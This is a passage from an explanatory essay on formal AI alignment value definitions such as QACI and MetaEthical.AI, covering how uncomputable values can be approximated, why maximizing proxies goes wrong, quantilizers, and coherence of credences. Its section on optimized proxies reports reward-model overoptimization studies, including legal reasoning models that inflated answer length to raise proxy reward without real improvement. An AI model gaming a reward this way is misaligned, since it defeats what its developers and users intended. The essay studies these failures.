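The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, replaces the imaginary room with a change to something that really happened. Tamsin Leake developed it at the research group Orthogonal, and *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, by Leake and Persson, gives its mathematics. Before the AI starts, a person's computer stores a unique block of data, the question, and the person later stores an answer. The definition specifies what the answer would have been if the block had contained something else, such as the text "return a good scoring of actions". The person's answer to that request is a mathematical expression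 that scores each action the AI could take. The expression can refer to the answer to a further question, so the person can pass on notes and continue the work over as many rounds as needed.

The formula refers to the person and to Earth only indirectly. It adds up contributions from all possible starting states of a universe, giving simpler ones more weight. Within each universe, it covers programs that can extract the question from the physical state of the world and replace it with another text. It gives more weight to simple and fast programs, and to changed worlds that share most of their past with the real one. Leake and Persson hope that most of the relevant weight will fall on our universe and the right computer. The AI's own observations, which might include its code and a copy of Wikipedia, help narrow down the location.

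QACI has at least three parts that may be uncomputable:

- **The measure of simplicity.** Leake and Persson leave its exact form open. A measure based on Kolmogorov complexity would be uncomputable. They also suggest looking at a universal machine's tape after a certain number of steps. If the measure fixes the number of steps for each term and the weights have a known total, a program can compute it to any margin, because it can tell how much weight is still missing.
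- **The programs that extract the question.** The formula allows only programs that halt on every input. Determining whether a program does so is a Π₂ question, which is harder than the halting problem.
- **The answer.** If the person can use the ordinary language of arithmetic, the answer can depend on questions at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For example, it could score an action by whether a certain program prints forever.

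The AI has only finitely many possible actions, so some short program prints the best one. But we would still need a way to find that program, as with AIXI's lookup table for ten cycles.

### Three kinds of stand-in

A bounded system meant to follow one of these definitions has to use something else in its place. It can cut the computation short (truncation), replace an uncomputable quantity with a computable one (substitution), or leave the expression as it is and estimate its value from evidence.

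| Definition | Truncation | Substitution | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI | Stop searching for shorter descriptions after a fixed time | Measure compression with an ordinary file compressor | Infer people's reflective values from what they say and do |
| Christiano's formalization | Use the draft that the person has after a week | Use a brain scan instead of the simplest program that fits the record | Predict the person's conclusion |
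| QACI | Add up only the first terms of the sums | Allow only programs that halt within a fixed number of steps | Identify the person and predict the answer |

Ku's "finite approximation" could mean truncation or substitution, which fail in different ways. If the program truncates the search for short descriptions, running it for longer can correct the result. If it substitutes a file compressor for the search, more computing power only produces the compressor's answer sooner. The compressor will never find some kinds of pattern, such as the one in the digits of π, and a brain whose behavior followed such a pattern would look more complicated than it is. Substitution gives the AI a new value definition, which it can evaluate perfectly while still being wrong about the original.

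Truncating a sum can leave out what matters even when the numerical error is tiny. In QACI, the weight of each moment in a universe's history falls with the square of the number of computing steps needed to reach it. If step n has a weight of 1/n², all the steps after the first million add up to only about a millionth. But if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps to reach the present, the present has a weight of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and a sum that stops after a million steps omits it, along with the person who was supposed to answer.

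Leake relies on estimation instead. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, one character objects that simulating a whole universe is uncomputable, and another replies that the AI will manage by "making reasonable guesses". The example is guessing which of two things someone in the room is more likely to be thinking about. We could phrase this as a question about every universe that starts simply and eventually contains this room. Answering it that way would take an absurd amount of computation, yet people who know the person can make a decent guess. Leake adds that an AI could ask people for help, so it should be able to guess at least as well as they can.

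This is a good argument that an expression can be impossible to compute but still possible to estimate. It works less well for conclusions that people would reach only after centuries, because nobody can check a guess about the end of an idealized deliberation the way we can ask someone what they were thinking about. An AI could practice on shorter cases by predicting what a person will conclude after a week of thought, then checking the prediction a week later. Success would be some evidence that its method works, but a week of thought may not resemble centuries of it. It is also hard to specify in advance what makes an estimate of such a conclusion good enough to act on.

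Ku also expects a practical version of MetaEthical.AI to rely on estimation. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a commenter suggested inferring preferences from all sorts of data about people instead of reading them from the brain. Ku replied that a scaled-down AI could use heuristics to make its best guess from such data, but that it should have an accurate concept of what it is trying to approximate. This seems right, since an AI has a reason to correct its heuristics if it treats their output as evidence about something else, but not if its goal is whatever they output. Whether any of these stand-ins comes closer to the defined value as computing power grows is a separate mathematical question.

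### What an exact definition achieves

If a definition has a definite value, people can be wrong about it even when nobody can compute it. When two researchers disagree about whether Christiano's deliberator would favor a certain policy, they are answering the same question, and at most one of them is right. If they disagreed about whether the policy was "good" without defining the word, they might only be using it differently. Leake makes a related distinction between the formula's value, which is fixed in advance, and the AI's uncertainty about that value. The AI therefore cannot improve its true score by changing its own beliefs, and since the formula takes no input from the AI, the AI cannot influence the score in any other way.

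People can also find mistakes in an exact definition without evaluating it. A reader noticed that Ku's method for combining preferences only ranked outcomes from best to worst, which doesn't show whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.5. The middling outcome is better than the gamble if it is worth 0.9 and worse if it is worth 0.1, but the ranking is the same in both cases. Ku agreed and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead. The reader could not have noticed this problem in a vaguer proposal to "combine everyone's preferences fairly".

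Leake and Persson similarly considered that an attacker might copy the question elsewhere in the universe so that the formula would pick out the attacker's answer. They added a rule that favors the copy closest in time to the expected one. It is hard to know whether the rule is enough, but critics can at least look for a case where it fails.

However, an exact expression might not have a value. Christiano's deliberator might never reach a conclusion, and the answer in QACI might not be valid mathematics. Leake and Persson give invalid answers no weight, but this doesn't help if all the answers are invalid.

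Exactness also doesn't show that a definition captures what people meant by "good". One critic of MetaEthical.AI asked how the program can tell a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. For example, becoming crueler because of a head injury is a distortion, but giving up a prejudice after deciding that it is unfair is not. This explains how the definition works, but someone who distrusts higher-order criteria will still disagree with the result.

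Another critic worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that many people would rather not reflect further. Ku answered that the program follows only correct reasoning from a person's basic standards, and argued that such biases are a greater problem for Christiano's definition, which simulates the entire person. The critic preferred Christiano's definition because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. Ku conceded that a definition built on one theory of ethics could be brittle, and suggested checking whether the theory matches our concept of "ought". Ideally, the theory could also correct itself.

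The hardest objection concerns the first stage of Ku's program, which attributes beliefs and desires because they explain the brain well. The commenter who wanted to use all sorts of data asked who this explanation is better for. A being with perfect knowledge of physics could predict everything a person does without mentioning beliefs or desires. The commenter would want such a being to interpret people by people's own standards of what counts as a belief or desire. Ku holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. But many roles can fit the same brain, and Ku's criteria select among them. These criteria make the definition exact, but whether they are the right ones is a philosophical question that computation can't answer.

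## Whether maximizing an approximate value comes near the true one

An agent that uses an approximation of a value definition will usually choose the option with the highest approximate score. That choice can be bad even if the approximation's average error is small, because the highest-scoring option may be the one the approximation overestimates most.

### When one limit covers every error

Let V(o) be the true value of an option o and A(o) its approximate value, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. Let a be the option with the highest approximate value and b the one that is truly best. Then

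$$V(a)\;\ge\;A(a)-e\;\ge\;A(b)-e\;\ge\;V(b)-2e$$

If every option's score is within e of its true value, an agent that picks the highest-scoring option, a, over the truly best option, b, loses at most 2e, because a scores at least as high as b, a is overestimated by at most e, and b is underestimated by at most e. The loss can be almost that large. If e is 1, b is worth 10 but scores 9, and a is worth 8.01 but scores 9.01, the agent picks a and loses 1.99.

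The bound also holds for gambles. If the score of every outcome is off by at most e, so is any probability-weighted average of the scores, and an agent that maximizes this average loses at most 2e in expected value.

The proof uses only two errors, the overestimate of the chosen option and the underestimate of the best option, b. If the approximation never overestimates anything, the loss is at most the amount by which it underestimates b. For a lower semicomputable value, the estimates only rise toward the true value, so that amount shrinks to zero. The true value of the option that maximizes the stage-k approximation then converges to the best attainable value, even with infinitely many options, provided each stage has a highest score. MetaEthical.AI has no such guarantee, because a better estimate of Kolmogorov complexity can raise or lower its values.

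### When each option converges separately

Suppose option 0 is worth 1 and every other option is worth −100. The stage-k approximation gives every option its true value except option k, which it scores at 10.

| | Option 0 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Maximizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | Option 0 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 | −100 | Option 1 |
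| Stage 2 | 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 | −100 | Option 2 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 | −100 | Option 3 |

The approximation is wrong about each option at one stage at most and right about it from then on. Yet at every stage the maximizer picks the one option with a wrong score and gets −100 instead of 1. More computation only leads it to a different option worth −100. The largest error at every stage is 110, so the 2e bound allows a loss of 220 and is too weak to rule out this result.

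Spot checks would almost certainly miss the one wrong score. Testing a million options drawn at random from the first trillion would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

With finitely many options, the error for each shrinks to zero, so the largest error does too. Once the largest error stays below half the gap between the best option and the next best, the maximizer always chooses correctly. But there is no general way to tell when this has happened. Suppose option 0 is worth 1, and option 1 is worth −100 if Antihydra ever halts and 10 if it never does. A program that scores option 1 at 10 while Antihydra is still running will eventually settle on the right choice, and may have done so already, but nobody can confirm it.

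Every bounded system has finitely many options, but often too many for this to help much. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters. If the approximation overrated each message at a different stage, as in the example, no computer would ever get through all the stages.

### Attributing values by simplicity

In MetaEthical.AI, a small error in measuring how well a decision algorithm compresses a brain's behavior can change the values the program attributes to a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that two algorithms fit a person's brain equally well in every other respect. Under algorithm A, she wants above all to live near her family, and under algorithm B, she wants to get away from them. The shortest descriptions a search has found take 410 bits for A and 450 bits for B, so the program picks A by 40 bits. The true figures are 400 and 380,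 so it should have picked B by 20.

The mistake is modest in bits. The two estimates are off by 10 and 70 bits, so the 2e bound allows the chosen algorithm to be up to 140 bits longer than the best one, though it is only 20 bits longer. But the attributed values change completely. If moving next door to her parents is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, the program overrates it by the full range of the scale. That option's value stays at 1 until the search finds a description of B shorter than the best one for A, and then drops to 0 in a single step.

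The 2e bound limits the loss only in whatever the program maximizes, which at this stage is compression. A tiny change in the compression scores can still replace one set of values with another, so the bound does not limit the loss in value.

The final comparison may also be impossible to confirm. The direct way is to prove that no program of 380 bits or fewer outputs A, and there are more than 10¹¹⁴ such programs. Descriptions of real brains would be far longer, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of this kind above a certain complexity.

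### Expected values that do not exist

Sometimes an approximation has no true value to approach. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis about its environment some positive probability, as Solomonoff induction does. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any action it has not yet tried is undefined.

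The proof depends on the busy beaver numbers. The table of a six-state Turing machine takes about 60 bits to write out. Suppose another 1,000 bits turn this into the hypothesis that pressing a certain button will create one happy life for each step the machine takes before it halts. The hypothesis then has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁰, or about 10⁻³¹⁹. But the record six-state machine takes so many steps that multiplying their number by 10⁻³¹⁹ still gives an enormous number. As the number of states increases, the largest payoffs grow faster than any computable function, while the probabilities shrink no faster than a computable one. The expected-value sum therefore has infinitely many terms with a size of at least 1, so it cannot converge.

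*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe over time. If a program can find, for any level of utility, observations that guarantee at least that much, then every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if the same holds for losses, it is undefined. Experience doesn't help, because infinitely many of the hypotheses that cause the problem fit any finite history.

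A bounded system that sums over the first million hypotheses gets a definite value for each action and can choose the highest, so it would not notice the problem directly. But the next hypothesis may reverse the ranking, and these reversals may never end.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses. It could care about something other than its own observations, which puts it outside the theorem but does not guarantee convergence. It could also have an uncomputable utility function, such as one that values a sequence of observations by its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, but a simple hypothesis can only produce a simple sequence, so utility grows too slowly to offset the falling probability. If the nth program has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, for example, its output has a complexity of at most about log₂ n. Expected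 utility therefore sometimes converges for an uncomputable utility function when it would not for a computable one.

The simplest remedy, as de Blanc says, is a bounded utility function. AIXI already has one, because its rewards are bounded and discounted. A bound also limits the error from leaving out hypotheses. If every outcome is worth between 0 and 1, and the omitted hypotheses have a total probability of at most 0.01, leaving them out lowers each action's expected value by at most 0.01, so the maximizer loses at most 0.01. For the Solomonoff prior, though, there is no general way to tell how much probability the omitted hypotheses have.

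Boundedness is not enough by itself, since every score in the table above lies between −100 and 10 and the maximizer still fails at every stage. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives sufficient conditions in a related setting, where programs design their successors and selection concentrates on one level of fitness. Expected utility also converges if the average utility of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness. Without a bound, one rare kind of program can prevent this. For example, if a catastrophe has probability 1/k at stage k and causes a loss of k², its probability shrinks to zero while the expected loss grows to infinity. In the example of the two algorithms, the values are bounded but the continuity condition fails.

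### Evidence from optimized proxies

Researchers have studied the same problem with proxies, measures that stand in for what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system has three possible answers to a prompt, and the proxy score is weighted 60% on true acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

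| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy is a good guide on the system's usual answers, where its score has a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability. But a maximizer always gives the third answer, whose acceptability is 0.4, while the system averages 0.74 without any optimization.

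Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

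With more optimization, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best results come from about 150 samples per answer. At about 24 million samples, the answers are no better than the original ones, and beyond that they are worse. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Adding a penalty for divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

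*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula, which Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, also describes methods that train no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward.

Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected gold reward 1 point above average. The score overstates the gain, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that their proxies' errors must have had some other pattern.

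How well maximizing a proxy serves the true value depends heavily on how rare the proxy's largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty for diverging from the original model weakens. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that very large ones are less rare, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true utility than the original model.

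Suppose that errors in the proxy reward exceed x with probability 1/x², so that errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². If a model shifts 0.1% of its answers to such cases, its average proxy reward rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. A penalty for divergence therefore barely discourages the shift, even though it achieves nothing useful and leaves the other 99.9% of answers no better than before. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

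More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. In their theory, which treats the rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, the gain is at most

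$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of the rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, 500 times as much data raises this limit by only about 37%. The data fitted the predicted square root of log M very well (R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy). A plain log M fitted almost equally well, and slightly better for that proxy when the comparisons were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log M, since optimizing harder than the data can support risks over-optimization.

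Maximizing some proxies does not improve the true value, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the proxy rewarded surface features such as length. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes distinguishing a lack of benefit from a disaster by measuring an agent against two reference values. The baseline is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophe falls much of the way to the orthogonal value. By this standard, the legal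 models' training was useless rather than harmful. The 2e bound compares an agent only with the best option, so it does not show whether people would have been better off without the agent.

In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for an agent to maximize it safely without limit. They assume that the agent knows its environment and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The proxy then needs at least D/p bits, where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If the threshold is 0.5, the arbitrary goal gives 0.01 (including an allowance for its spread), and p is one in a million,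 the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. For a realistic coding agent, they suggest it would need millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but argue that this changes little if an agent can reach a whole group no more reliably than a single outcome in it. That condition seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent running a power grid could nearly always keep the lights on, even if it could rarely bring about one exact sequence of events.

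### How far this evidence carries over

The target in these experiments was computable. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward peak because they could calculate it at every step. With an uncomputable value, people could not track the peak like this and would need another basis for deciding when to stop.

The errors also have different causes, since a reward model learns from limited data and a stage-k approximation is computed before some programs halt. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about approximations to an uncomputable value. The busy beaver numbers show how large the errors from unfinished computation can be if the value is unbounded.

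Another difference favors approximations. The proxies stayed fixed while the optimization increased, but extra computing power can improve an approximation as well as the search for high scores. In the table of stages above, an agent that considers only options 0 to k − 1 at stage k always picks option 0, because the approximation corrects any wrong score before the agent considers that option. However, no program can set a safe pace like this for every limit-computable value, because none can work out in general how long to wait before considering each option.

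The basic mechanism still applies when the target is uncomputable. In the example with three answers, the maximizer would give the third one even if nobody could compute acceptability, because its choice depends only on the proxy scores. The experiments are therefore good evidence that selecting for a high score also selects for overestimates, but they don't show how quickly this would happen with an uncomputable target.

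### Averaging over candidates

An agent could average over several interpretations of a person instead of picking the simplest, but this changes little if each extra bit halves an interpretation's weight. Algorithm A gets about a trillion times the weight of B under the bounds of 410 and 450 bits, while B gets about a million times the weight of A under the true figures, so the average still switches almost completely from one set of values to the other.

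A gentler weighting helps more. Suppose the weight halves only every 20 bits, so that A gets 80% under the current bounds and 33% under the true figures. One option is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, a second is worth 0 under A and 1 under B, and a compromise is worth 0.85 under both. The compromise has the highest average in both cases, so the agent chooses it before and after the correction, and it falls only 0.15 short of the best option under either A or B. This works only if such a compromise exists and the two sets of values share a common scale. The gentler weighting also needs a justification, since it differs from the one in the original definition.

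Averaging is better justified when the score is the correct expected value given all the agent's evidence. The option the agent picks is then worth exactly its score on average, however hard the agent optimizes. Aouad and colleagues use this fact to prove that a proxy can come close to their upper limit. Real reward models' scores are not exact expected values. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which cautious scores or ensembles of several reward models reduced over-optimization, but according to the title of one of those studies, ensembles do not eliminate it.

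Averaging cannot remove an error that all the candidates share. In the table of stages, averaging two successive stages gives each misjudged option a score of −45, and the agent safely picks option 0. But if the wrong score for option k lasted from stage k to stage 2k, averaging those stages would leave it unchanged.

### Limited optimization

Another reply is to optimize less. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the concern with an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people usually take. It ranks them by proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

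If the base distribution in the example with three answers is the system's usual answers and q is 50%, the top half consists of the third answer, with its 2%, and the first answer, which makes up the other 48%. The quantilizer's expected acceptability is then 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the unoptimized system and 0.4 for the maximizer. It falls to 0.80 at a q of 10%, and at 2% the quantilizer always gives the third answer, as the maximizer does.

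No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the proxy leaves out some harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. With a q of 10%, a side effect that does 1 unit of harm on average under the base distribution would do at most 10 units on average.

Quantilizers can even solve the problem in the table of stages. Suppose the base distribution picks option 0 half the time, option 1 a quarter of the time, and so on. At stage 20, the misjudged option has a base probability of about one in two million. With a q of 10%, the quantilizer picks it about once in 200,000 choices and otherwise picks option 0, for an expected value of about 0.9995, which rises at later stages.

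The guarantee holds only if the omitted effects are harms that stay small under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* explains this assumption using a teacher who writes the reward function. The teacher may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. Without some such assumption, no strategy can guarantee good results. The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent quantilizes ten successive actions separately with a q of 10%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

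Marklund and colleagues prove that with any positive number of bits of information, however small, optimizing some proxy to a limited degree does better than acting without information, as long as the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right degree. A quantilizer with a fixed q doesn't generally converge on the best option, because it keeps choosing at random among the top fraction. It gives up some of the value a perfect maximizer would get in exchange for a limit on how badly it can do.

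### Expectations about a value nobody can compute

An agent may not need to evaluate its utility function. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues against the view that a rational agent must have a computable function that assigns a number to every complete possible world. He uses the example of a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it once is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this utility from a complete record of the days, because it has to keep reading until it finds a press, and if the button is never pressed, it never finishes.

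The agent can nevertheless have a sensible expectation. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that it will never press the button, 25% that it will press it on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days, these figures are 1/9 and about −7.8. Each step is simple arithmetic. Since pressing the button is worth 10, the agent should press it immediately.

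Demski bases this on the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms, which assign values to events rather than to complete worlds. The values have to be consistent with each other. If a picnic is worth 10 in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the chance of rain is 30%, the picnic must be worth 7. But the agent can value the picnic without describing a whole world.

This is a good answer to the claim that a computable agent cannot have uncomputable preferences. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild defines a computable agent as one whose probability and utility functions are computable, and lets the utility function apply to coded descriptions of gambles or events. The agent with the button meets that condition for events such as "no press by day three", even though it could not compute the value of every complete record.

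But the example works because its probabilities are easy to compute. A reviewer of the post doubted that the approach handles uncomputable utilities as easily as the post suggests. Suppose that coin flips choose a program on the first day, and a machine presses the button on day n if that program halts after exactly n steps. A program can compute the probability of any finite record of presses, but the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which is uncomputable. The agent's expected utility is then uncomputable, like the utility itself.

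Demski would replace exact expectations with estimates from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. He admits that this method does not guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt. If delay has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. Its beliefs would be coherent at every moment, but it would end up with the worst outcome.

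There may also be no best choice to approximate. If pressing a button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, waiting one more day is always better, but waiting forever is worst. The agent can get within 0.01 of the upper limit by pressing on day 100, so it should choose a small margin and press once it is within it. Similarly, if all of an agent's estimated expectations are within e of the correct ones, maximizing them loses at most 2e in expected value. Coherence alone does not guarantee such a bound, because estimates can be consistent with one another and still be far from the truth.

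## Whether coming closer to an ideal is an improvement

Philosophers can measure how far people are from one ideal, probabilistic coherence, and have proved some of the benefits of coming closer to it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A person's credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. For example, their credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1. The axioms also require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated. Elizabeth Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, points out that most people would give an unproven mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5, which hardly seems irrational.

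According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, a common answer is that people ought to approximate unattainable ideals of rationality, and that better reasoners approximate them more closely. Critics such as Richard Foley and Alvin Plantinga thought such ideals were irrelevant to human beings. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, replied that an unattainable ideal can still matter, but only if we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. In his analogy, a machinist with a lathe never produces a perfect cylinder, but the specification is still useful because one can measure how far each part is from it, and because closer parts generally work better in the machine. Defenders of coherence therefore need a measure of closeness and a reason to think that closer is better.

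### Guaranteed losses and guaranteed inaccuracy

One way to measure incoherence is with bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but that together lose money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. With credences of 0.55 each, she would pay $1.10 and lose 10 cents.

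Another way is to measure accuracy. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is better. Ann's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether it rains or stays dry.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
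| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | none | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If Ann moves from 0.6 towards 0.5 on both claims, she reduces her sure loss and improves her score whatever the weather. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 removes the sure loss, but it makes her score worse if it stays dry.

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved that, for suitable measures, a step of any size straight towards the nearest coherent credences makes a person more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, which Jackson reviews, Staffel adds that some moves also reduce guaranteed betting losses. She thinks approaching coherence is like learning a language, where every bit of progress is useful, rather than competing for a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing.

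For a claim with credence a and its negation with credence b, the two benefits have simple formulas:

$$\text{sure loss}=|a+b-1|\qquad\text{guaranteed gain in Brier score}=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$$

The second formula gives the largest improvement in accuracy that Ann could guarantee by changing her credences, which is 0.02 when both are 0.6. This is also the squared distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones. The two are equal for any number of claims, and for other measures of accuracy if we measure distance in a matching way. So when credences are less incoherent, the improvement that could be guaranteed by changing them is always smaller.

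Someone can be closer to coherence and still be less accurate. Suppose Ben has coherent credences of 0.1 in rain and 0.9 in no rain. If it rains, his score is 1.62, much worse than Ann's 0.52. Compare a customer who pays $100 for a coat that the same shop also sells for $10 with one who pays $500 for a coat that it also sells for $499. The first customer wasted more money, even though the second spent more. If we think the first is the worse shopper, we may also think Ann is the worse reasoner, but that judgment needs a further principle about what makes someone rational, and nobody has a conclusive argument for such a principle.

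### When the nearest coherent credences are the wrong ones

The safe move can also be worse than another if a person has relevant evidence. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, as it should be, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. Someone could buy a $1 bet on each side from him for a total of $0.40, and he would have to pay out $1, a sure loss of $0.60.

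The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving there eliminates the sure loss and improves Joshua's Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 whichever way the coin lands. But since he knows the chances, he should move to 0.2 and 0.8 instead. His score would then be 1.28 if the coin lands heads and 0.08 if it lands tails, or 0.32 on average.

The safe move can even worsen a choice that Joshua was getting right. Konek offers him two options:

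| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua decides by his credence in heads, he chooses G as long as that credence is below 1/3. He therefore makes the better choice at 0.2, but switches to F when he passes 1/3 on the way to 0.5, which lowers his average payoff by 0.8. If he decides by his credence in tails, he chooses G only when that credence is above 2/3, so moving to 0.5 isn't enough. Moving towards 0.5 in both can only harm his choice between these options, even though it makes him more coherent and more accurate. Moving towards 0.2 in heads and 0.8 in tails keeps his correct credence in heads and eventually corrects his credence in tails.

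Konek concludes that protection from Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be coherent, and so equally safe from Dutch books, but the forecaster will make better decisions. Konek proposes measuring practical value, like accuracy, with scoring rules such as the Brier score. If the rules for the two are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value. This repairs the general argument, but such a score averages over many possible decisions, so any single decision can still get worse.

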